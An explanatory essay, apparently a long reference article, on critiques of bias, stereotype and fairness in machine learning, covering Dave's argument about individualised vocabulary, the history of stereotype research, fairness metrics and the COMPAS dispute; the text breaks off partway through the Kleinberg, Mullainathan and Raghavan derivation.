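# Systemic harm from algorithms: critiques of bias, stereotype and fairness in machine learning

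## What makes a harm individual or systemic

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores or sorts people, together with the rule that turns the scores into decisions. Courts use these systems when deciding whom to detain before trial, banks when lending, and employers when choosing whom to interview. Machine learning researchers who study the resulting harm usually call it bias, stereotyping or unfairness, and usually measure it in one system at a time. Critics from law, philosophy, sociology and computer science call this approach too "individualised". They argue that institutions, markets and long runs of separate decisions also do harm, which cannot be found by inspecting one system.

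In a bail decision, for example, a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. A risk assessment tool gives the judge an estimate of how likely the person is to commit another crime. COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use, bases its estimate on the answers to a series of questions and does not take race as an input. Such a tool may output a label, high or low risk, or a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten people with that score go on to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that this can be true even if the particular person before the judge never reoffends.

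The harm a score does depends as much on the rule for using it as on the software. If the court detains everyone above a certain score, a score that is too high can put a harmless person in jail for months. If the county offers high scorers beneficial services, the same mistake gives that person help they did not need. A tool that makes this mistake more often for Black defendants than for white ones therefore looks much more unfair when high scores lead to jail than when they lead to services.

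### Three complaints behind one word

Critics who call an approach to harm "individualised" may be making any of three separate complaints. One is that the usual approach attributes harm to a prejudiced mind. In an essay for the research institute Data & Society, Kinjal Dave (2019) argues that "bias" and "stereotype" are theories of individual perception, so people who call an algorithm biased treat it as a flawed person and dwell on the intentions of the technologists behind it. A search for bad intentions behind a bail tool may well find none. The programmers may have meant well and the judges may follow the scores exactly, yet poor defendants may still sit in jail more often than rich ones.

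Another criticism of individual fairness is that it is hard to decide which people are similar. Individual fairness applies the widely held view that fairness means treating like cases alike. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so two defendants of the same age with the same record should receive the same score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank that turns down a Black applicant and accepts a white one because the white applicant earns more. The two applicants may not be alike, or a lower income may be part of what being Black amounts to in that society, in which case the bank has treated like people differently.

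Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and loan default, so a poor person who would do neither will struggle to show that they differ from their neighbours. The philosopher Grant, whose argument the same entry summarises, calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Comparing individual applicants with one another takes the neighbourhood as given.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2022) argues that research on algorithmic fairness is too narrow in scope because it considers only decision points, in isolation from their surroundings. A decision point is the moment when one decision-maker decides about one person, as when a judge releases or detains a defendant. Green gives the example of college admissions. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores treats them alike at the moment of decision, but if Black children have had worse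 schools, the college will carry that inequality forward.

To see the problem, one has to look at the schooling that comes before the college's decision and at what happens to the people it rejects. Interaction and the structure of networks also matter. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis on how to audit such systems, traces much unfairness to them rather than to isolated predictions.

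### Levels of harm

To describe what lies outside the decision point, Dave borrows terms from Camara Phyllis Jones, a physician and epidemiologist who studies racism and health. Dave describes Jones's framework as having three levels of analysis: micro (individual), meso (institutional) and macro (systemic). Algorithms can play a part at each level.

Harm is individual when one person treats another worse. Albright (2019, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) examined judges who were free to follow or ignore bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to override the recommendation when the defendant was Black, imposing cash bail where the tool had not advised it, so the extra harm came from their discretion.

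Institutional harm comes from an organisation's rules and routines, whatever its members intend. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithms in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. One example is software that screens families for children at risk of maltreatment, which can amplify an existing bias against poor parents. Any caseworker who follows the scores will pass that bias on, even if they have no prejudice themselves.

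Creel and Hellman (2022) give an example of systemic harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Suppose a bank trains its lending tool on data that happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who all defaulted. The tool learns to give applicants with that name lower scores, and the bank refuses a creditworthy Jamila a loan for no good reason. Creel and Hellman do not think this arbitrariness is a moral problem in itself, because Jamila can try another bank. But if every lender uses the same tool, or different tools trained on the same data, she cannot borrow anywhere. No single lender's records would show this, because each lender knows only about its own refusal.

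Jones (2000) set out the framework in *Levels of Racism* with three different labels: institutionalized, personally mediated and internalized racism. Institutionalized racism means unequal access by race to a society's goods, services and opportunities, and it covers both the institutional and systemic levels of Dave's version. Personally mediated racism is prejudice and discrimination between people. Internalized racism, in which members of a stigmatized race come to accept others' low opinion of them, is not a separate level in Dave's version. Health researchers do use the other scale. *Types of Racism and Health Disparities and Inequalities among Cancer Patients* (2024) puts federal and state laws at the macro level, and school systems, health care and government bodies at the meso level.

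In both versions, Jones writes that institutionalized racism needs no identifiable perpetrator, and illustrates this with an allegory. A gardener who prefers red flowers to pink plants the red seed in rich soil and the pink seed in poor soil. Each year the flowers drop their seed into the box where they grew. Ten years later the gardener looks at the scrawny pink flowers and concludes that red was the right choice. After the first planting, the pink flowers stayed small as long as nobody changed the soil. Even if someone persuaded the gardener to stop plucking pink blossoms, the soil would still be poor. If an algorithm were added to the story and trained on ten years of measurements, it would predict the height of the flowers very well, and its accuracy would strengthen the gardener's mistaken belief that red is better.

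Systemic harm, in the broad sense, is any harm that nobody can see or remedy at a single decision point. It includes institutional harm and harm that builds up over many decisions, as Jamila's does. It also includes what philosophers call structural injustice, which is unjust disadvantage that many people and institutions produce together, often with no single wrongdoer.

### What the usual numbers measure

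A fairness metric is a statistic that compares how one system treats different people or groups. Most metrics in use measure group fairness, which requires some rate, such as the selection rate or an error rate, to be equal across groups. To define the main rates, suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups and flags some of them as likely to reoffend, and researchers later learn whether each person did.

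| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | | 500 | 250 |
| People flagged | | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags | flagged and reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | flagged and do not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Selection rate | people flagged ÷ people scored | 50% | 25% |
| True positive rate | correct flags ÷ people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
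| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ people who do not reoffend | 40% | 13.3% |
| Precision | correct flags ÷ people flagged | 60% | 60% |

A judge will care about precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. It is 60% in both groups, so a flag is equally reliable in each. The tool also catches 60% of future offenders in each group. Defendants who would not reoffend will care about being wrongly flagged. This happens to 200 of the 500 such defendants in group A and 100 of the 750 in group B, so it is three times as likely in group A. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise precision, the rate of wrongful flags and the rate of missed offenders all at once, so someone has to choose which to equalise.

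The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy at one point defines the false positive rate as the share of all flags that are wrong. That quantity is one minus precision, not the false positive rate, and here it is 40% in both groups. A reader who used this definition would conclude that the tool wrongly flags people equally often in both groups, and would miss the gap between their actual false positive rates, 40% and 13.3%.

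In US employment law, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted the four-fifths rule in its guidelines on employee selection. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group rate, federal agencies will generally take this as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical. An employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing that it is a valid measure for the job. The four-fifths rule is used to apply the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral employment practice can be unlawful because it burdens one group more and lacks sufficient justification.

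In the guidelines, "selection" means being chosen for something people want, such as a job or a promotion. To apply the rule to the table, suppose the tool screens job applicants and the employer interviews everyone it does not flag. Half of group A and three quarters of group B then get an interview, so group A's selection rate is 67% of group B's, which is below the threshold. Using the flag rates instead, 50% for group A and 25% for group B, would wrongly suggest that group B was disadvantaged.

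The rule may be withdrawn. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines violate the Constitution, and in October Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review.

### What group metrics leave out

Each rate in the table describes hundreds of defendants at once, so the complaint that fairness research only compares individuals does not apply to group metrics. That complaint applies to a small part of the field. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a survey of the research literature, found that group metrics dominate it, while researchers apply measures of individual fairness inconsistently and have not agreed on one. Group metrics also largely answer the complaint about prejudiced minds, because they can detect a gap in false positive rates whether or not anybody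 intended it.

These metrics are still open to the complaint about scope. An auditor calculates them from a table of each person's group, the decision and the later outcome, all for one system at one decision point. The table does not show why people in group A reoffend twice as often, or whether the police merely catch them twice as often, which matters because the data behind real tools usually record arrests. It also does not show what detention does to the people detained. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) observes that disadvantage lies in the impact of a decision rather than in the decision itself, and that the classical metrics assume a favourable decision is worth the same whatever the person's later outcome. For example, a selection rate counts two loan approvals equally, even though a loan helps a borrower who can repay it and may ruin one who cannot.

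Even the law's broader assessment covers only one employer at a time. Under the EEOC guidelines, the total selection process for a job is assessed first, and the separate tests within it usually only afterwards. If thirty employers reject a candidate because of the same vendor's score, that candidate is counted in thirty separate calculations, and each employer's process may be judged fair.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluated fairness corrections to a vendor's early warning system, which flags students as "at-risk". The data used a single label, "unsuccessful", for students who left for lack of money, left to care for relatives or failed their courses. The researchers could not determine whether the different rates for international students came from the algorithm, from admissions or from unequal support. They concluded that their fairness metrics could not show which institutional decisions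 led to differences in success.

Suppose group B had the same counts as group A in every row of the table. All four rates would match, and the system would pass the four-fifths rule. The court would still be detaining 200 people in each group who would not have reoffended, and some of them might lose a job or a home as a result. A landlord or an employer might also be using the same score to turn them away.

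## Stereotype and bias as theories of the individual mind, 1922 to 2019

When an algorithm treats Black defendants or female applicants worse than others, people usually call it biased and seldom racist or sexist, even when that is what they mean. Kinjal Dave begins the essay for Data & Society by asking why, and looks for the answer in the history of psychology. Dave traces today's "bias" to "stereotype", which the American journalist Walter Lippmann popularized in *Public Opinion* (1922), and argues that both words describe something that happens in one person's perception.

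### Lippmann's stereotypes

Lippmann wanted to explain why people misjudge public events. Nobody sees more than a small part of the world firsthand, so everyone pieces the rest together from reports and imagination. They do this with ready-made pictures, which Lippmann called stereotypes, so that "we define first and then see". For example, he wrote that Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister at the Paris peace conference of 1919, saw a German type that he had learned to see since 1871. To Clemenceau, a blustering Prussian landowner was an authentic German, but a labour leader who admitted the empire's guilt was not.

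Dave quotes Lippmann's definition of a stereotype as "a distorted picture or image in a person's mind" that comes from culture rather than experience. That wording does not appear in the chapter where Lippmann introduces the term, and it makes him sound more hostile to stereotypes than he was. He thought seeing everything afresh was exhausting, and wrote that giving up all stereotypes "would impoverish human life". He cared about which stereotypes people held and how gullibly they used them. Dave also argues that psychologists later dropped the word's negative sense and kept the idea of an inescapable mental shortcut, but Lippmann already had that idea.

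Lippmann also did not have mainly social groups in mind. He retells an experiment at a psychology congress in Göttingen, where two men burst into the hall, fought, fired a shot and ran out within about twenty seconds. Forty observers immediately wrote reports. Only one got fewer than 20% of the main facts wrong, and thirteen got more than half wrong. Lippmann thought this was because they had seen their stereotype of a brawl. Newman (2009), in *Was Walter Lippmann Interested in Stereotyping?*, found that social psychologists often cite the book but seldom read it. Many believe that it is chiefly about prejudice and that Lippmann originated the concept of stereotypes, and Newman rejects both beliefs.

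Dave mainly criticises Lippmann for mentioning culture without theorising it. This is partly right. Lippmann named the nursery, the school and the church as places where people hand on stereotypes. He described a Fourth of July pageant in a car-making town, where foreign-born factory workers climbed into a giant pot in their national costumes and came out in derby hats, singing the American anthem. He also thought that stereotypes defend people's position in society, and he read Aristotle as justifying slavery by teaching the Greeks to see their slaves as slaves by nature. But Lippmann wrote about how the slaveholder saw things and said little about the laws and markets that made someone a slave.

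Lippmann's larger purpose was still institutional. According to *The casual cruelty of our prejudices* (Bottom and Kong, 2012), he had served in government during the First World War and wanted to explain how officials make bad policy. He proposed a social science that would help governments and businesses do better. Researchers in many fields adopted the word "stereotype" but forgot his theory of policy. So the psychologists who came after Lippmann contributed at least as much as he did to the narrow focus on the individual mind, which Dave traces to him.

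### From stereotype to implicit bias

In 1933 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly measured stereotypes by giving people a list of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "dishonest" and asking which of them fitted Germans, Jews and other groups. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji (2002) writes in an encyclopedia article that researchers of that period treated stereotypes as false by definition, but that researchers now care less about whether a belief is accurate than about how people use it. "Many neurosurgeons are men" may be true, but someone who concludes from it that a particular woman cannot be a neurosurgeon is stereotyping.

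Gordon Allport's *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954, though Dave's essay dates it to 1945) prepared the way for this view. EBSCO's *Prejudice and stereotyping* quotes Allport's definition of prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". Banaji credits Allport and Henri Tajfel, a later social psychologist, with the idea that stereotypes come from ordinary categorisation. On this view, people have to sort others into kinds to perceive them at all, and they then expect each person to be like the rest of the kind. Everybody therefore stereotypes, including people who wish nobody harm.

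If stereotyping is part of ordinary perception, people may do it without knowing, and asking them about their beliefs will not reveal it. From the 1980s, psychologists therefore turned to reaction times. In one method, a person sees the name "Jane" straight after the word "nurse" or "doctor", and responds faster after "nurse". The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald, Banaji and others developed in the 1990s, measures how quickly people can pair faces or names from a social group with words such as "scholar" or "athlete". Researchers take a faster pairing as a sign of a stronger association. Patricia Devine (1989) found automatic racial stereotypes in people whatever their level of conscious prejudice, although later work found that automatic stereotyping and conscious prejudice are related.

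"Bias" became the general word for prejudice, stereotypes and discrimination. A current textbook chapter, Noba's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, calls them emotional, cognitive and behavioural bias respectively. Each is something that a person feels, thinks or does.

### Institutional racism

In *Black Power*, the civil rights organiser Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles V. Hamilton distinguish individual from institutional racism with two examples from Birmingham, Alabama (Ture and Hamilton, 1967). White terrorists bombed a Black church there and killed children, an act of individual racism that they note most of society deplored. Five hundred Black babies also died in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care, which they call institutional racism. It was harder to trace to particular people, it came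 from "established and respected forces in the society", and far fewer people condemned it.

Dave dates the phrase "institutional racism" to this book, but Carmichael had already condemned "institutional racism" in a 1966 speech at Berkeley, as Schlager Group's *Stokely Carmichael's "Black Power"* records. Dave takes the phrase to mean that accepted institutions produce racially unequal outcomes, but Ture and Hamilton required more. They defined racism as basing decisions and policies on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group", and wrote that institutional racism relies on anti-Black attitudes throughout society. Anyone applying their definition to a bail algorithm would have to look for the attitudes that keep it in use. Under Jones's definition, which requires no identifiable perpetrator, unequal access to goods and opportunities is enough.

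Philosophers have since turned the contrast into one between kinds of explanation. Ayala-López and Beeghly, in *Explaining Injustice*, define an individualistic explanation of injustice as one that refers to people's preferences, beliefs and choices, and a structural explanation as one that refers to factors beyond the individual. Haslanger (2015), in *Social Structure, Narrative and Explanation*, imagines an employer named Greg who hires a less qualified white man over a Black man and a woman. Greg is knowingly racist and sexist in the old version of the story and implicitly biased in the new one, but both versions explain inequality as the combined effect of many people like Greg.

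Haslanger thinks that implicit bias contributes to injustice, but gives cases that neither version fits. In one, Jason, who is poor, takes the first bus of the morning to a factory job that starts at six. The city cuts the service for lack of money, his employer's rules do not allow a change of shift, and he loses the job. This could happen without anyone being biased against Jason, even implicitly.

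### Dave's argument and its weak points

Dave applies these two traditions to algorithms. Schools, businesses and governments use algorithms to carry out their policies, so algorithms work at the level of institutions. A word for individual perception therefore misdescribes them, and draws attention to what programmers intended and away from the power of the organisations they work for. The word also doesn't specify who the victims are. Dave points out that people have many biases, and that critics of algorithms care about the ones that continue to harm historically oppressed groups. Dave recommends terms that already refer to institutions and their victims, so that those responsible can be held to account whatever their intentions. Examples are "institutional racism" and "oppression", the word Safiya Noble uses in her work on search engines.

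The history in this argument cannot carry its conclusion, because a word's origin does not fix its present meaning. "Bias" is also much older than social psychology, and statisticians use it with no mind in view:

bias = average estimate − true value

A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy on average has a bias of two kilograms, whatever its maker intended. Much of the computer science literature uses the word in this sense or a similar one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes.

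The statistical sense of bias also has a gap. Suppose one in five people commits an offence in each of two districts, and the police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. An algorithm that predicts exactly those rates has no statistical bias as a predictor of arrest, yet it rates people in the first district as twice as risky even though they offend no more often. The algorithm is biased only if the true value is taken to be the rate of offending. The error then comes from the difference in policing, which the formula for statistical bias does not include.

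A stronger objection is that researchers were using "bias" for institutional problems long before 2019. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996) called a computer system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them, they divided such bias by its source:

- Preexisting bias has its roots in social institutions and practices. An employer that rarely promoted women might build a program from its old promotion records.
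- Technical bias comes from technical constraints. A screen that has room for ten results, in alphabetical order, favours firms whose names begin with A.
- Emergent bias arises in use. A test written for native speakers of English might be fair until an employer gives it to recent immigrants.

None of the three requires a prejudiced programmer, and the first is close to what Dave asks people to look for, so people can use the word "bias" and still think about institutions. Dave offers no evidence that people who say "bias" look for bad intentions more often than people who say "racism", which many readers also understand as an accusation against a person. In US law, the search for a culpable individual also has causes other than vocabulary.

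Dave's reasoning about institutions also has a gap. Dave writes that if algorithms function at the level of institutions, they enforce policies of institutional racism within a structurally racist society. But institutions have many policies, and some of them reduce racial inequality. Whether an algorithm increases that inequality depends on how the organisation uses it. In the bail example, the same high score could lead to jail or to help.

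Two parts of the argument survive. One is that researchers really did borrow from the psychology of the individual. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2017 the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test to such tables. In place of reaction times they used cosine similarity, which is higher the more nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a word *w* and two sets of words, say male terms and female terms, they calculated:

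association of *w* = average similarity to the male terms − average similarity to the female terms

A positive score for "engineer" would mean the word is closer to the male terms. A person's fast reaction is evidence of an association that the person may be unaware of, whereas an embedding's score describes patterns in text that millions of people wrote. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that cognitive psychology has heavily influenced the study of algorithmic bias, and warns that applying human bias tests uncritically to algorithms can mislead.

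The sentence "the algorithm is biased" also leaves out most of what a victim or a regulator needs to know. A fuller statement about the tool in the earlier table would be: "Among defendants who would not reoffend, the court jails 40% of group A and 13% of group B, because it detains everyone the tool flags." From this, a reader learns who is harmed, how, and which organisation could stop it. A writer could add the word "biased" to this statement without losing anything, but the word often appears without these details. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues (2020), which found that researchers on language software define "bias" vaguely and seldom explain why the behaviour they measure is wrong.

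"Institutional racism" can be just as vague if nobody names the institution and the rule. It can also excuse individuals from responsibility. Ture and Hamilton warned that "respectable" people excuse themselves because they would never bomb a church, while they continue to support officials and institutions that do harm. A structural account of the harm from a risk assessment tool still needs to include the person in county government who signs the contract for it.

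### Stereotypes in image search

If a stereotype is a picture in someone's mind, an algorithm that repeats stereotypes should do harm by changing minds. Few researchers had tested this before Wang, Bai and colleagues, including Blodgett, ran a series of experiments on gender and image search. They reported the experiments in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024) and presented them at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness in 2025.

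They first asked which mistakes involve stereotypes. Eighty people, half of them women, looked at objects from a standard collection of photographs and marked those that Americans associate with men or with women. A majority of those asked about an object agreed on a stereotype for only 13 of the 80 objects, among them handbags, ovens, ties and trucks. Nobody saw a stereotype for 18 objects, including the keyboard, which earlier researchers, relying on their own intuition, had used as an example of a male stereotype.

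The main experiment had 600 participants. Each saw a page of results from a photo album search, with eight pictures, three of them wrong. In the first version, the search was for "oven" and the three wrong pictures all showed women. In the second, they showed men. The third version kept all eight pictures from the first and changed only the search word, to "bowl", which carries no stereotype. This was possible because the five correct pictures contained both an oven and a bowl. Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

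Afterwards the participants wrote tags and captions for new pictures, as a measure of behaviour. Online workers like them label the photographs used to train image software, so a change in how they labelled pictures could have carried the stereotype into the next system. They then saw the search page again and answered questions about their beliefs, such as who tends to be the homemaker and how competent women are. Other questions measured their attitudes, including how much they admired or pitied women and how strongly they held protective, condescending sexist views. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

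They did find that the mistakes hurt. They asked 100 people to rate how personally harmful various errors were, from 0 to 9. In a further study, 120 people sorted a larger set of 600 objects, and 300 others rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them feel. The table gives the difference in average rating between errors that fit a stereotype and two other kinds of error. A positive number means the stereotypical error felt worse.

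| Stereotypical error compared with | Participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral error | 100 | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Error that reverses the stereotype | 100 | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Neutral error | 300 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Error that reverses the stereotype | 300 | +0.25 | −0.34 |

The last figure for men comes largely from things people wear. Men were more upset when the software detected lipstick or a skirt on a man than on a woman. Wang and colleagues suggest that this distress may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, in which case they would give it less weight. They conclude that reported harm cannot be the only guide to which errors to fix. This supports Dave's case, because the ratings alone do not show whose distress should count. The researchers had to consider the position of men, women and transgender people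 in society to decide that.

### What a ten-minute experiment can show

Because participants were randomly assigned, the three groups differed only by chance and by the page they saw. The experiment would therefore have detected a large immediate change in beliefs, but it might have missed a small one. If the 600 participants are treated as three groups of 200, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance after correction for several comparisons. The experiment would almost certainly miss an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. If such effects lasted and added up, a hundred exposures would shift beliefs by a full standard deviation, but the effects could equally fade within the hour. The experiment cannot show which would happen.

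Every participant, including those in the comparison group, had already seen thousands of pictures of women in kitchens, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing three more. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio (2022) that used occupations few people have heard of, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter), and did find an effect on beliefs. This suggests that search results can teach a stereotype to people who do not yet have one, but it does not show that search engines taught people the old stereotypes or sustain them. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people for years or compare places that adopted a technology at different times. Wang and colleagues also recommend long-term studies.

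Much of the harm from algorithms does not depend on changing anyone's beliefs. A tool that gives a woman a low score can keep her from getting an interview even if everyone at the company thinks as they did before. Haslanger argues that stereotypes can also do harm in this way, and takes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Late one night in Detroit, Anderson stopped at a petrol station with a warning light on in her car. A young Black man came over to help, holding up his hands, and told her not to worry, because he was not there to rob her. Neither of them believed the stereotype, but he still had to disown it before he could offer to look at the car.

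## Fairness as a formula, 2011 to 2019

A test for discrimination does not have to depend on what anyone thought or intended. From 2011, computer scientists wrote such tests as mathematical conditions on a system's decisions. A programmer could then have a computer search for the most accurate or most profitable system that met the condition. Such a condition is called a constraint because it limits the search.

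### A distance between people

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined individual fairness mathematically. They took their main example from a newspaper report about an online tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", contained parents aged 25 to 44 with a median household income just over $50,000. The bank Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show each visitor, raising the concern that it might steer minority customers towards worse offers.

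Their constraint is that the outcomes of two people may not differ by more than the people do:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are as different as possible. M(x) is the set of chances the system gives person x, one for each possible outcome, and D measures how far two such sets differ. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the two chances of a yes. Suppose two loan applicants are 0.1 apart. If the bank gives the first a 70% chance of approval, it must give the second a chance between 60% and 80%.

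The system has to give each applicant a chance of approval, because a strict cut-off would approve one of two nearly identical applicants and reject the other. Among the systems that meet the constraint, the bank may pick the one that loses it the least money. The constraint is weak on its own, since a bank could satisfy it by giving everybody the same chance.

The outcome then depends on who sets the distance between people. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture who is truly similar, but they conceded that it would probably be only "society's current best approximation". They also pointed out that institutions already use distances of a kind. Lenders use credit scores, and some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students,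 which moves them closer to students with higher scores.

The mathematics works equally well with a bad measure of similarity. If a regulator adopted credit scores as the measure, any injustice in the scores would become part of the definition of fairness, and a bank that followed them would meet the constraint. Dwork and colleagues knew that their approach, which they called "local", covered one decision-maker at a time. They quoted the economist H. Peyton Young, who wrote that no invisible hand turns just decisions at the micro level into just outcomes for society. Green's complaint about isolated decision points came eleven years later.

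### Equal rates

Group fairness compares groups, so it doesn't require a measure of distance between people. Its simplest version, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), requires the same selection rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that Feldman and colleagues (2015) also wrote the looser four-fifths rule as a formula.

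Hardt and his co-authors saw two faults in demographic parity, both of which Dwork and colleagues had already described. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This could happen without malice if the lender had little data on one group. Dwork and colleagues added that a firm might also choose badly on purpose, to discredit the group. Second, if one group repays its loans more often, even a lender who knew exactly who would repay could not lend to only those people without violating the rule.

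Removing race or sex from the data does not solve the problem either, because a computer can often infer them from other information. Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed equalised odds, which requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, the decision does not depend on their group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which for a lender means only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A predictor that makes no errors satisfies both rules.

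The main rival to equalised odds defines fairness by what a score means. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity requires equal precision, meaning that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. A calibrated score can violate predictive parity. Suppose scores match reoffending rates in both groups, and a court flags everyone who scores above 0.5. If the flagged people in one group all score 0.6 and those in the other all score 0.8, precision will be 60% in the first group and 80% in the second.

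Green uses "separation" for the family of measures that includes equalised odds and "sufficiency" for the family that includes calibration and predictive parity. He writes that sufficiency is the most widely used, partly because machine learning models usually satisfy it without special effort.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS, the risk assessment tool sold by the company Northpointe. It opened with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80. Borden had a juvenile record of misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35 and had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater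 low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

Any imperfect tool will produce some pairs like this, so the reporters also obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above, on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk". The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

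| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged as higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffenders the tool missed | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants 1.9 times as often as white ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

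Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and answered that a flag was about equally reliable for both races. It called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores. ProPublica replied by quoting the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said the same system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

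In the same reply, ProPublica confused the false positive rate with the share of flags that were wrong. It wrote that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. The tool was in fact wrong about 37% of the Black defendants it flagged and 41% of the white ones.

The false positive rates would matter most if a flag led directly to punishment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed a simple rule that gives a long penalty to everyone above a cut-off and a short one to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the gap between the long and short penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 100 days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who were not arrested again would have served about 21 days more, on average, than their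 white counterparts.

### Why the measures conflict

Each side had accurately reported a different measure. Chouldechova showed why an imperfect tool cannot equalise them all when groups reoffend at different rates. The share of a group that reoffends is its base rate, *p*. In a group of N people, *p*N reoffend, and the tool correctly flags a proportion of them equal to the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying these together gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)N people who do not reoffend gives:

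false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, precision and the true positive rate were both 0.6 in each group, but the base rates were 0.5 and 0.25. The formula gives:

- Group A: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40
- Group B: (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.13

The last two factors are the same in both lines, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. The court could bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's without changing precision by ignoring two of every three flags in group A, chosen at random. It would then catch only 20% of the future offenders in group A, compared with 60% in group B.

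Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that need not involve any cut-off. They required calibration within each group, in the strict sense that each score matches the rate at which people with that score reoffend. They also required that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend do too. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

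*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

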